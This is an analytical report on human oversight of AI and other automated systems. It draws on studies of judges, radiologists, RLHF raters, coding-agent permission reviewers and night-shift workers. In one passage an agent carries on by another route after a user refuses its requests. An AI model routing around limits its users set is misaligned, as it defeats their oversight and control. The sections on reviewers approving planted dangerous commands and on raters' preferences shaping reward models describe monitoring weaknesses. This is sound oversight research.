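A reviewer who disagrees with the AI is useful only if the disagreement tends to be correct. In a 2023 working paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang measured this for individual American judges who use a risk score to decide on bail. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges did no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

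Such a comparison is difficult because nobody learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Courts in the study assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so judges saw similar defendants but released different shares of them. The researchers used those differences to estimate the missing outcomes. They could then compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of people, so that a strict judge would not look good merely for releasing fewer. The study covers a conventional risk score, not current AI, but it is one of the few that evaluate individual people on their overrides.

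A much more favorable figure comes from medicine. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cites a study in which radiologists overrode an AI in about 2% of cases and were right nearly nine times in ten. The study covered 32,501 scans for lung clots over 18 months at Northwell Health, an American hospital group. Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*, reports that the radiologist and the AI agreed on 97.8% of scans. Later review upheld the radiologist in 85.6% of the cases where they had rejected the AI's flag and in 89.8% of those where they had reported a clot that the AI had not flagged. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, which covered an earlier conference presentation of the same scans, reported that the AI was right in 23% of the disagreements,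 about twice the share in the published paper.

The higher figure counts only cases in which the radiologists disagreed with the AI. If a radiologist accepted a wrong answer, the scan was counted in the 97.8%. So even if the higher figure is correct, it does not show whether they caught nine in ten of the AI's mistakes or far fewer.

It also matters whether radiologists see the AI's output before they write their reports. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, a 2023 study of 3,316 patients, ran the AI only after the reports were written. The radiologists and the AI disagreed in 95 cases, in which the radiologists had missed 60 clots and the AI had missed 23. Counting false positives as well, the AI was right in roughly seven out of ten disagreements, nearly the reverse of the Northwell result. The hospitals differed, but a reversal is also to be expected because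 a radiologist who can see the AI's flag will accept it when it points to a clot they had overlooked. Those cases never become disagreements, so the remaining overrides are the ones the radiologist felt sure about.

The share of overrides that are correct also depends on the quality of the AI. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, a 2026 study of 650 scans, the AI's output differed from the radiologist's report in 546, and a specialist sided with the report in all but two of those. A reviewer who always rejected that AI's output would have an almost perfect override record, so override records can be compared only between reviewers who work with the same AI.

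### Skill or willingness to disagree

Reviewers may differ in skill or, like Ana and Carla, only in how readily they act on a doubt. Good evidence supports both explanations. In the X-ray experiment, the radiologists who did better without AI also did better with it, and the very experienced mammogram readers resisted wrong suggestions more often. But the teachers had the right answers in front of them, and many still left much of the error uncorrected.

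Attitudes to AI explain some of the second kind of difference. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, a 2026 experiment, people who trusted AI more in healthcare also tended to follow biased AI advice more often. The correlation was 0.35, so trust accounted for about 12% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. That is too little to justify choosing reviewers with a questionnaire about trust.

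Choosing reviewers simply for being stubborn would also be a mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists on average gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and that this helps explain why access to the predictions did not improve their performance. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, tested 231 emergency physicians in Türkiye with an AI that was always right. In 339 cases a physician first missed a collapsed lung and then saw the AI's alert. In 38% of those cases, the physician still did not order a further scan. A reviewer with the same stubbornness would stop sound actions and then refuse to reconsider.

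Skill probably matters more when faults are hard to recognise, and willingness when they are visible but awkward to challenge. An agent's actions include both kinds of fault, so the same reviewer could do well on one and badly on the other. Finding a subtle flaw in a thousand lines of code is more like reading a mammogram, while questioning a command that deletes a folder nobody mentioned is more like the teachers' checklist.

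### Whether selection or training narrows the gap

Selection should help if the organisation selects on the right thing. Years of service and enthusiasm for technology are poor guides, so it would have to use seeded tests. Take the ten reviewers from the earlier example, who caught 80% of faults on average with an observed spread of 12 points and a reliability of 0.89. If catch rates follow a normal curve, the top five of ten people score about 0.74 standard deviations above the average. Part of their lead is luck, and multiplying by the reliability removes it:

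expected gain = 0.74 × 12 × 0.89 ≈ 8 points

A team of those five would catch about 88% of faults. With only 20 tests per reviewer, the reliability falls to 0.44 and the expected gain to about 4 points. Both estimates assume that the five wouldn't get worse at catching faults when covering twice as many shifts, as they would have to.

The evidence on training is less encouraging. Yu and colleagues introduced their radiologists to the AI and showed them example predictions before the experiment, but the large differences still appeared. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice. Knowing how AI fails doesn't seem to be enough for people to notice when it has failed in a particular case.

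Specific warnings may do a little more. In the 2026 experiment on biased advice, 93% of people warned about AI error later said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of those who were not warned. Noticing that an AI makes mistakes does not mean catching each one. Rigissa Megalokonomou, who worked on the study of teachers, told Monash Business School that people need to see how and when their own judgment is likely to go wrong. Her team is developing a training programme for teachers based on that idea. Practice on planted errors with immediate feedback seems the most promising form of such training, because reviewers rarely find out what they missed in their ordinary work.

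AI can also make reviewers more alike without any training. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a 2025 study, agreement between radiologists on whether an examination showed a fracture rose from 0.52 to 0.74 when they used AI. Greater agreement with the AI helps only where the AI is right. When most of the radiologists contradicted it, they were right in 76 of 86 cases, and deferring to the AI in those 76 would have been a mistake. The gap between reviewers can narrow because the weaker ones have improved or because the stronger ones have started to defer, so an organisation should check the catch rate before treating a narrower gap as an improvement.

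### People whose judgments train the model

Developers pay raters to compare a model's answers, and use the comparisons to train the next version. If a reviewer on duty wrongly approves an action, the damage is usually limited to that action, but a rater's consistent preference for the wrong kind of answer can become part of the model and remain after the rater's shift ends. Medical AI depends on people in the same way. The lung-clot tool that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied was trained on more than 15,000 scans that experts had marked, so the experts' habits with borderline cases could influence what the tool flags today.

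Raters often disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The raters who supplied the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Models and rating methods have changed a lot since then, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest, but it helps show what can't be learned from an agreement rate.

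Suppose all raters have the same preferences but each slips at random in 16% of comparisons. Two raters will agree when both are right or both slip, which happens 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). Two raters who never slip but hold opposite views on 27% of comparisons will also agree 73% of the time. As with occasion noise, repeating the comparisons would distinguish the two cases, because raters who slip would repeat their own earlier choice only 73% of the time, while raters with fixed views would do so every time.

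The distinction matters because random slips largely cancel out over many thousands of comparisons, while a lasting preference doesn't. A common method trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score r, so that the scores predict the raters' choices:

probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose raters often choose between a confident answer and a more hesitant one, and they pick the confident one 60% of the time. The reward model will score confident answers about 0.4 higher. If the developer had hired a different group that picked the confident answer 75% of the time, the difference would be about 1.1. Collecting more comparisons from the same group would only make the estimate of that group's preference more precise.

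Training can then exaggerate the preference. The developer adjusts the main model to produce answers with high scores, and if nothing else counts against confidence, the model may end up sounding confident nearly all the time, even though raters chose the less confident answer 40% of the time. Even if a company changes its reviewers every eight hours, every shift will check a model with the same learned preference until the developer retrains it.

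## What repeated approving does to a reviewer

Someone who answers a coding agent's permission requests may make hundreds of decisions in a day, so habituation could set in well before fatigue does.

### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem for the Royal Air Force with the Clock Test, in which observers watched a clock hand for two hours and reported the rare moments when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly. Mackworth published the results in 1948 and recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes.

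Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement and have found it in many laboratory tasks. The evidence from real work is thinner and less consistent. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) found only four earlier studies. A wartime radar report showed a decline, and a Norwegian study of mammograms showed a small one. A later radar study and a study of airport baggage screeners showed none.

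Approving requests differs from the Clock Test because a request stays on the screen until somebody answers it. A reviewer is therefore unlikely to miss one, unlike a person watching an agent's log scroll past, who is in much the same position as the radar operators. The danger is that the reviewer answers a request without reading it. If few requests should be refused, this may be more likely from the start, before the reviewer's attention declines. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, describe a well-established "prevalence effect", in which radiologists find a smaller share of the abnormalities in a set of test images when the set contains fewer of them, perhaps because they expect each image to be normal.

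### One dangerous command per tester

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the most direct measurement of people approving an agent's commands, 143 testers (13.6%) refused a clearly dangerous command. Partway through each coding session, a research vendor replaced the text of one permission request with such a command and recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour. With so many testers, chance could have moved the refusal rate by only about 2 percentage points either way.

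Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session caught it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests. The company's automated check did equally well no matter how long the session lasted, and it missed only 6 commands that a tester had refused.

Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the 17% and the 5% come from different people. The two groups should be comparable if the vendor chose at random when to show the command, but Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose. Testers who approve requests without reading them also tend to reach their fiftieth request sooner. Part of the drop could therefore come from which testers were still answering requests at that point, rather than from the effect of 50 approvals.

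The single test also doesn't show whether the 143 testers who caught the dangerous command are reliably better reviewers. A second dangerous command would have helped to settle this. If every tester had the same 13.6% chance of catching each command, about 19 of the 1,053 would have caught both (0.136² × 1,053). If the same 143 people caught every dangerous command and nobody else caught any, all 143 would have caught both.

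Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for the testers, so the drop could be a loss of skill or a change in strictness. Suppose testers wrongly refused 3% of safe commands at the start, the same rate at which users refuse permission requests in real use. Their sensitivity would then be 0.93. If they still refused 3% of safe commands after 50 requests, their sensitivity would have fallen to 0.24. But if they refused only 0.5% of safe commands by then, their sensitivity would be unchanged, and they would just have become more reluctant to refuse commands.

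Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made the automated check the default, so a low human score suited it. The testers had no project of their own to protect, but they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Better conditions would probably raise the 13.6%, but it is hard to say by how much. Even the early figure means about five in six testers approved a plainly dangerous command before much repetition, so shorter sessions would address only the smaller part of the problem.

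In real use, people reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents and 3% of its individual permission requests, which suggests that they have not stopped disagreeing with the agent altogether. Some of this gap must come from the plans themselves, since people can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety. But plans also arrive less often and describe something the user cares about, so the gap is some reason to think that reviewers engage more when requests are rare and meaningful.

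Many users eventually turn off some or all of the requests. In Anthropic's data, 62% had either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Such a user has made one decision in place of hundreds, and a catch rate measured on the remaining requests would not cover the actions that no longer need approval.

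### Code reviewers who approve more over time

Anthropic's experiment can't show what happens over months because each tester took part in a single session. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share software. These reviewers submitted 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. Each review ended in an approval, a request for changes, or comments without a verdict.

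| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, requests for changes halved, and comments fell by 22%. The approval rate rose less between the first and second halves of each reviewer's record, from 30.1% to 36.8%, because each half averages over the extremes.

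About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. The standard deviation of the individual shifts was 25 points, about four times the average shift, but most of that variation is probably due to chance. The median reviewer submitted 17 reviews, or about eight in each half, and with an approval rate of one third, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of up to about 23 points. The study is therefore good evidence that the group changed, but it doesn't reliably show which reviewers did.

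The extremes are harder to explain by chance. Of the 400 reviewers, 52 never approved anything and 5 approved everything. If every reviewer had the same one-third chance of approving and had submitted only the minimum of ten reviews, about 7 would never have approved and almost none would always have approved. So there were lasting differences between reviewers as well as the general drift. These may not be differences in strictness, because some projects may have people who only comment and leave the approval to a colleague.

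### Habituation or justified trust

A rising approval rate is worrying only if the quality of the code did not justify it. The agents received updates during those months, so their code may have improved, but the study did not directly measure its quality. Yu, Jia and colleagues consider three explanations (justified trust, pressure from a growing backlog, and habituation) and favour habituation under a growing workload.

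Some checks narrow the possible explanations. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. The typical size of the agents' changes stayed the same, which is evidence against the work having become simpler. Approvals also followed the number of agent reviews a person had done more closely than they followed the date, whereas a general improvement in the agents should follow the date.

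That last check is weaker than it looks, because each reviewer's count of reviews rises with the date, and the two are hard to separate in a typical record of 17 reviews. The code could also improve as the reviewer gains experience, because a team that has worked with an agent for months learns which tasks to give it and how to describe them.

The researchers rely most on the comments. Reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most, with a correlation of −0.56, and the researchers argue that justified trust would have left the depth of inspection unchanged. But comments mainly record the problems a reviewer found. Someone who reads better code just as carefully will approve more of it and comment less, so the correlation would appear whether reviewers became less careful or the code improved. The median response time rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this is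 also inconclusive because it includes the time a change spent waiting for anyone to look at it.

Habituation is a reasonable reading of these results, but they don't establish it. To establish it, researchers would have to trace which approved changes later proved faulty, or use seeded tests early and late in each reviewer's record.

People often choose to read less, and this can be sensible. Interviewees in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. They readily accepted output that mattered little and were warier of using important output directly. But some realised only afterwards that they had been checking less. Anthropic's usage data show a similar trend among Claude Code users, who choose how much to delegate. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and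 experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

Some rough arithmetic shows how much evidence such trust would need. Reading a request is worth the time if

chance of a fault × chance that reading catches it × cost of the fault > cost of reading

Suppose reading a request takes 20 seconds and catches half of all faults, and each missed fault takes ten hours to repair. Reading saves time on average as long as more than about one request in 900 is faulty. A reviewer who has seen n sound requests and no faulty ones can be 95% confident that the true fault rate is below roughly 3/n. After 50 sound requests that limit is 6%, far above one in 900. The reviewer would need to see about 2,700 sound requests in a row before that evidence alone justified approving the next one without reading it.

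The calculation also assumes that the reviewer would have known if any of those requests had been faulty. Someone who approves without reading learns very little from the approval, because a missed fault may surface much later or never. The reviewer's confidence can therefore grow with each approval even though they have gained almost no evidence. This is the best reason to doubt that a long run of approvals justifies trust, and it applies even if the agent is improving.

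Reviewers may approve requests without trusting the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval can come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep a project moving. Refusing can also be frustrating. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit they had tried to set. A reviewer who learns that refusing leads to more requests has a reason to stop refusing, whatever they think of the agent. A company should therefore be careful about using a reviewer's past approvals to decide what the agent may do without asking.

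### A model in which asking more often catches less

If every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, a system that asks about more actions could end up letting more dangerous ones through. Turan explores this in a simulation. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for a fixed number of reviews, the capacity C, and then gets worse with each further review:

reliability at review number ℓ = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

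A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review. The chance of catching one then falls to 60% by the 45th review and reaches its minimum of 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, 20 of them faulty and spread evenly. If the reviewer is asked to approve all 200, their average reliability is 38%, and they catch between 7 and 8 faults. If a filter sends them only 60 actions, including 16 of the faulty ones, four faults go unreviewed, but the reviewer's average reliability rises to 79%, and they catch between 12 and 13.

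Cutting the number of requests helps only if the filter separates safe actions from unsafe ones reasonably well. If it had picked the 60 actions at random, they would have included only 6 faults, and the reviewer would have caught about 5, fewer than by reviewing everything.

Turan ran the simulation on the 125 coding actions mentioned earlier, which a language model or fixed rules had scored for risk. Many of the actions were deliberately difficult.

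| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases the best policy was to ask about most of the actions, but not all. It still covered most of them because the risk scores did not separate safe actions from dangerous ones very well. Capacity mattered more than the choice of policy. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 who had to check everything still let through less than one with a capacity of 25 under the best policy. If people differ in capacity, the right number of requests depends on who is on duty.

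No human reviewer took part in this. Turan assumed the shape of the decline and says that the result follows from that assumption. Turan also left out recovery after a break and assumed that glancing at a trivial command takes as much effort as making a difficult judgment.

The simulation's most doubtful assumption for AI oversight is that fresh reviewers make no mistakes, though Turan acknowledges that real ones do. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. If that is roughly typical, reducing the number of requests could at best keep the catch rate near 17%, and the organisation would have to find out why fresh reviewers miss so much. The simulation usefully shows that more requests can mean less safety, but it is not a sound basis for setting a limit of 25 or 50 requests.

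### Mammogram readers who did not miss more

The strongest evidence against a general decline comes from breast cancer screening in England, where two specialists read every mammogram. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, ran a randomised trial in 46 screening centres with 360 readers and almost 1.2 million women. Readers read mammograms in batches, typically of about 35 women. If attention declines towards the end of a batch, two readers who follow the same order will be least attentive for the same women. For half of the batches, the two readers therefore used opposite orders, so that at least one of them would be fairly fresh for each woman.

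Changing the order made no difference. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order. The second reader could often look up the first reader's decision, which might have hidden an effect, but the result was the same in the 16 centres whose software prevented this.

Individual readers raised fewer false alarms as they went through a batch. They recalled 6.4% of women for further tests at the first position and 4.6% at the fortieth, yet their chance of finding a cancer stayed practically the same. The 2024 analysis by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues covered runs of up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more, and also counted cancers that came to light within three years of the screening. The average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55 over such a run and the recall rate fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, again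 with no significant fall in the share of cancers detected. In signal detection terms, readers needed more evidence before recalling a woman but remained about as good at distinguishing women with cancer from those without.

The evidence is firmer for 40 cases than for 200. At 40 cases, the odds of detecting a cancer were 1% lower than at the start, with a confidence interval from 7% lower to 5% higher. Compounding the 2024 estimate over 200 cases gives an interval from about a fifth lower to slightly higher, so a moderate decline in very long sessions is still possible. The Norwegian study of 610,104 women did find that correct detections fell by 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19%.

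Anthropic's testers and the mammogram readers may have changed in the same way, by flagging fewer cases as they went on. For the readers, this mostly removed false alarms. But the testers caught a low share of dangerous commands to begin with, and an even lower share later in the session. An organisation whose reviewers refuse less as a session goes on would need seeded tests to tell whether they are raising fewer false alarms or missing more dangerous commands.

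Mammogram readers are specialists who must read at least 5,000 cases a year, and their centres audit how many cancers they miss. They look at each image for as long as they want and largely choose their own breaks. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think this control over pace helps explain why the laboratory findings did not carry over to mammogram reading. They cite a study of 22 baggage screeners whose performance declined little when bags came at a low or medium rate but did decline at a high rate. A developer who approves an AI agent's commands can also, in principle, take as long as they like, but the agent stands idle until they answer, and few employers measure what they miss.

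Making many decisions does not seem to be harmful in itself. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) tested the popular idea that each decision uses up mental energy and makes later ones worse. They studied nurses who assess medical problems by phone for a Swedish service, and published their hypotheses before running the main analysis. If the idea is right, tired nurses should fall back on the urgency rating they give most often, or choose higher ratings to be safe. The researchers compared nurses late in a shift with colleagues who had just started and were taking calls at the same time. They also compared calls before and after breaks. In all the main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if there was no difference as if the predicted effect existed.

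The study measured only whether the pattern of the nurses' ratings changed, not whether the ratings were right. But a habituated reviewer falls back on a personal default when approving another request, and the nurses did not. Unlike someone approving commands, a nurse hears from a new person with a new problem on each call and has to ask questions before answering. The similarity of requests may wear reviewers down more than their number does. Nobody appears to have tested this directly in AI oversight, although it would be easy to run an experiment that held the number of requests constant and varied how similar they were.

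### Whether skill fades with long use of AI

Habituation might disappear after a break or a change of task. A loss of skill would last longer, and it would make the reviewer worse at judging even the requests they read carefully. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI." Mitchell and colleagues argue that users who rely on agents from the beginning may never develop the skill.

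The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at how well 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. Sánchez reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 examinations after, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

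The study had no comparison group, so something else that changed at the same time may have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived, and that the heavier workload could have been the cause (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Those totals also imply that doctors used AI in about half of the later examinations. If they tended to use it for certain kinds of patient, the patients they examined without it would no longer resemble the earlier group.

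A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
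|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After they stopped using it, their detection rate did not differ significantly from their original rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, so they had neither lost skill nor clearly learned anything lasting. The experienced doctors hardly changed.

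The trial makes a large and rapid loss of skill less likely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, not far from the Polish result. Most of the doctors did only about 100 examinations with AI, while a developer may use a coding agent every day for years.

Detection rates differed much more between doctors than they changed over time. Before the six experienced doctors had used AI, their rates ranged from 12% to 37%. Some of that range reflects different patients, since the doctors worked at different clinics. Even so, a centre worried about missed polyps would probably learn more by comparing its doctors on similar patients than by looking for an effect of AI on their average detection rate.

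Finding polyps without help is also a slightly different skill from noticing that an AI has missed one. Similarly, a developer who writes less code by hand may get slower at it but still recognise a dangerous command. Neither trial measured how well people catch an AI's errors after long use. A study of that would have to give the same reviewers comparable tests with planted errors over months or years, alongside a group that kept doing the work by hand.

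## Long shifts and night work

AI agents can run through the night, so someone may have to check a risky action at four in the morning, perhaps ten hours into a shift. The evidence on how well people judge at such times comes mainly from studies of doctors, food inspectors and judges. None of these studies measured people overseeing AI agents at night. They show how tiredness affects similar work, but the effect on a reviewer's catch rate could be quite a bit larger or smaller.

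### Time awake and the body clock

Sleep researchers usually explain alertness with two processes, following a model that Alexander Borbély published in 1982. One is sleep pressure, which rises while a person is awake and falls during sleep. The other is the body clock, which runs on a cycle of about 24 hours and promotes wakefulness by day and sleep by night, however long the person has been awake.

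A common version of the model gives sleep pressure, S, a value between 0 and 1:

after t hours awake: S = 1 − (1 − S₀) × e^(−t/18.2)

after t hours asleep: S = S₀ × e^(−t/4.2)

S₀ is the pressure at the start of the period. Researchers derived the two constants from brain waves during sleep, so S does not translate directly into errors. But it helps explain why night work is hard.

Suppose a reviewer wakes at seven in the morning with a sleep pressure of 0.2 and stays up for a night shift. Her sleep pressure is 0.67 at 11 p.m. and 0.75 at 4 a.m. That is a small rise, so if she is much less alert at 4 a.m., the cause is mainly her body clock. During the day, the clock increasingly counteracts the growing pressure, which keeps people fairly alert until late evening. This effect then fades and is weakest at around four or five in the morning, when the pressure is near its highest. The clock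 also makes it hard to sleep for long during the day after the shift, so she may start the next night with some sleep pressure left over.

A nap reduces sleep pressure but doesn't reset the body clock. If the reviewer sleeps from 8 to 10 p.m. before starting, her sleep pressure at 4 a.m. is about 0.55, roughly what it would be at 5:30 p.m. on an ordinary day, but her body clock is still at its low point. Aquino, Shah and Kaplan (2025), in *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, repeat advice from American sleep specialists that naps before and during a night shift improve alertness and reduce the risk of error.

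Aquino and colleagues also report that people short of sleep are worse at taking in new information and assessing risk, and tend to persist with their first idea. Even with their eyes open, they can have microsleeps, which last a few seconds and often go unnoticed. In one experiment, radiologists looked at 20 bone X-rays at the end of a nine-hour day shift and again at the end of a nine-hour night shift. They were less accurate after the night shift, even though they took 36 seconds per case instead of 25.

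The English mammogram readers, by contrast, got faster as they worked through a long run of cases. Response times may therefore help an organisation tell a tired reviewer from a habituated one, although the two effects could cancel out in someone who is both.

### Radiologists' errors by shift and hour

Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (*Daytime, evening, and overnight*, 2023) analysed 5.9 million scans that an American company's radiologists read remotely between 2012 and 2016. Hospital radiologists later wrote the final reports, and a major discrepancy is a serious disagreement between the remote reading and the final report. Patel, Pizzitola and colleagues (*Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments*, 2020) studied 32 radiologists in specialist training at one hospital, where senior doctors rechecked 10,090 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis.

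| Scans | Day | Evening | Night | Extra errors at night, per 10,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common scans (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.14% | about 1 |
| Advanced scans (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.15% | 0.20% | 0.23% | about 8 |
| Abdomen and pelvis CT (Patel and colleagues) | 2.0% | not separate | 3.0% | about 100 |

All three differences between day and night are statistically significant, but the first is tiny, and with millions of scans almost any difference would be significant. Zhou and colleagues also report a risk ratio of 0.57 for common scans, which would make daytime reading little more than half as risky as night reading. Dividing the raw rates gives 0.93. A statistical adjustment may explain why the two ratios differ, but the raw rates are a better guide to how many errors patients faced.

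These are errors per scan, and most scans contain nothing serious to miss. If 5% of the advanced scans had a serious finding, and every discrepancy was a missed one, the share of serious findings caught would fall from 97.0% by day to 95.4% at night. A manager could accept that for ordinary requests, but perhaps not for irreversible actions.

The effect in the hospital study was much larger and grew during the night, with errors rising from 2.5% of scans in the first half of a night assignment to 3.7% in the second. Patel and colleagues counted both urgent errors and those that mattered only for follow-up care, which may partly explain why their rates are so much higher than those of Zhou and colleagues.

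Of the 32 radiologists, 22 had a higher error rate at night and 10 did not. This is no reason to think that night work didn't affect those 10, or to give them the night shifts. Each radiologist read only about 69 scans by day and made one or two errors. If night work raised everyone's true error rate from 2% to 3%, about 9 of the 32 would still look no worse at night by chance.

Errors also tend to come late in a shift. Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy*, examined 4,294 major discrepancies among 2.9 million scans, a rate of 15 per 10,000. The errors came an average of nine hours into the shift and peaked between 10 and 12 hours.

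The number of errors in a given hour depends not only on the error rate but also on how many scans radiologists read in that hour and how many shifts last that long. Still, if radiologists read at a steady pace through a 12-hour shift and time on shift didn't affect their accuracy, the average error would come after six hours. The late peak is some evidence that accuracy really declines, unless radiologists also read most of their scans late in the shift. Even if the risk per scan doubled in the final hours, that would add only about 15 errors per 10,000 scans read in those hours.

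Shifts with an error were also much busier, with 119 scans on average compared with 68 for all shifts. That looks like proof that a heavy workload causes errors. But a busy shift is more likely to contain an error even if every scan carries the same risk, simply because it contains more scans. In that case, the expected number of scans in a shift with an error is

mean + variance / mean = 67.6 + 60.2² / 67.6 ≈ 121

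Hanna and colleagues found almost exactly this, so the difference in workload does not show that radiologists made more errors per scan on busy shifts. Workload may still matter, but showing that would require comparing error rates per scan at different workloads.

### Studies that found no night effect

Several smaller studies found no clear decline at night. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) compared 993 overnight reports by trainees in Nottingham with the consultants' verdicts the next morning. The consultants disagreed with 14.5% of them, and the rate did not vary significantly by hour. Adding up the hourly figures gives 14.8% before 2 a.m. and 14.1% after. However, with so few scans, the study could easily have missed a rise of one or two percentage points, and it had no daytime reports for comparison.

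In a Finnish study, *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* (Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues, 2023), two specialists reread 1,006 X-rays of injuries without seeing the original reports. Errors did not differ significantly between morning, evening and night. But a corrected table in *Correction* (Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues, 2024) shows that the original readers found 89% of the abnormal X-rays by day and 84% in the evening and at night. Given the uncertainty in both figures, the true detection rate could be anything from about 1 percentage point higher at night to 11 points lower, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that night work is safe.

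Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, studied an arrangement closer to human oversight at a Shanghai hospital. Junior radiologists wrote 8,338 emergency reports, and senior radiologists checked them and corrected important mistakes. The seniors corrected 25.1% of reports by day and 21.9% at night, a difference that could be due to chance. The correction rate also fell significantly within each shift, from 28.9% to 22.2% by day and from 22.9% to 19.0% at night.

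Fewer corrections could mean that the juniors improved as the shift went on or that the seniors checked less carefully. If the juniors made important mistakes in 30% of their reports throughout the day shift, seniors who caught 96% of those mistakes early and 74% late would produce the same fall in corrections. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Seeded tests would distinguish between the two explanations, both here and when reviewers stop fewer agent actions at night.

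Which junior wrote the report seems to have mattered far more than the time of day. On day shifts, seniors corrected 13% of one junior's reports and 61% of another's, while the overall correction rates for day and night differed by 3 percentage points. Some of the gap between the juniors may come from harder cases or stricter seniors.

Night and day shifts also differ in ways other than alertness. The Shanghai radiologists handled 26 reports an hour by day but 20 at night, and after 2 a.m. they had about six minutes for each one. The hospital limited shifts to 12 hours and gave staff at least 24 hours of rest before a night shift, while day staff got no special rest. Rested people with more time per case therefore did the night work, so we can learn little from the comparison about how a tired reviewer with a full queue would perform.

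The cases can also differ at night, when emergencies make up more of the work and hospitals can put off routine scans until morning. Interruptions may be rarer at night, as Wu and colleagues suggest, or they may fall on a single person who also has to answer the phone.

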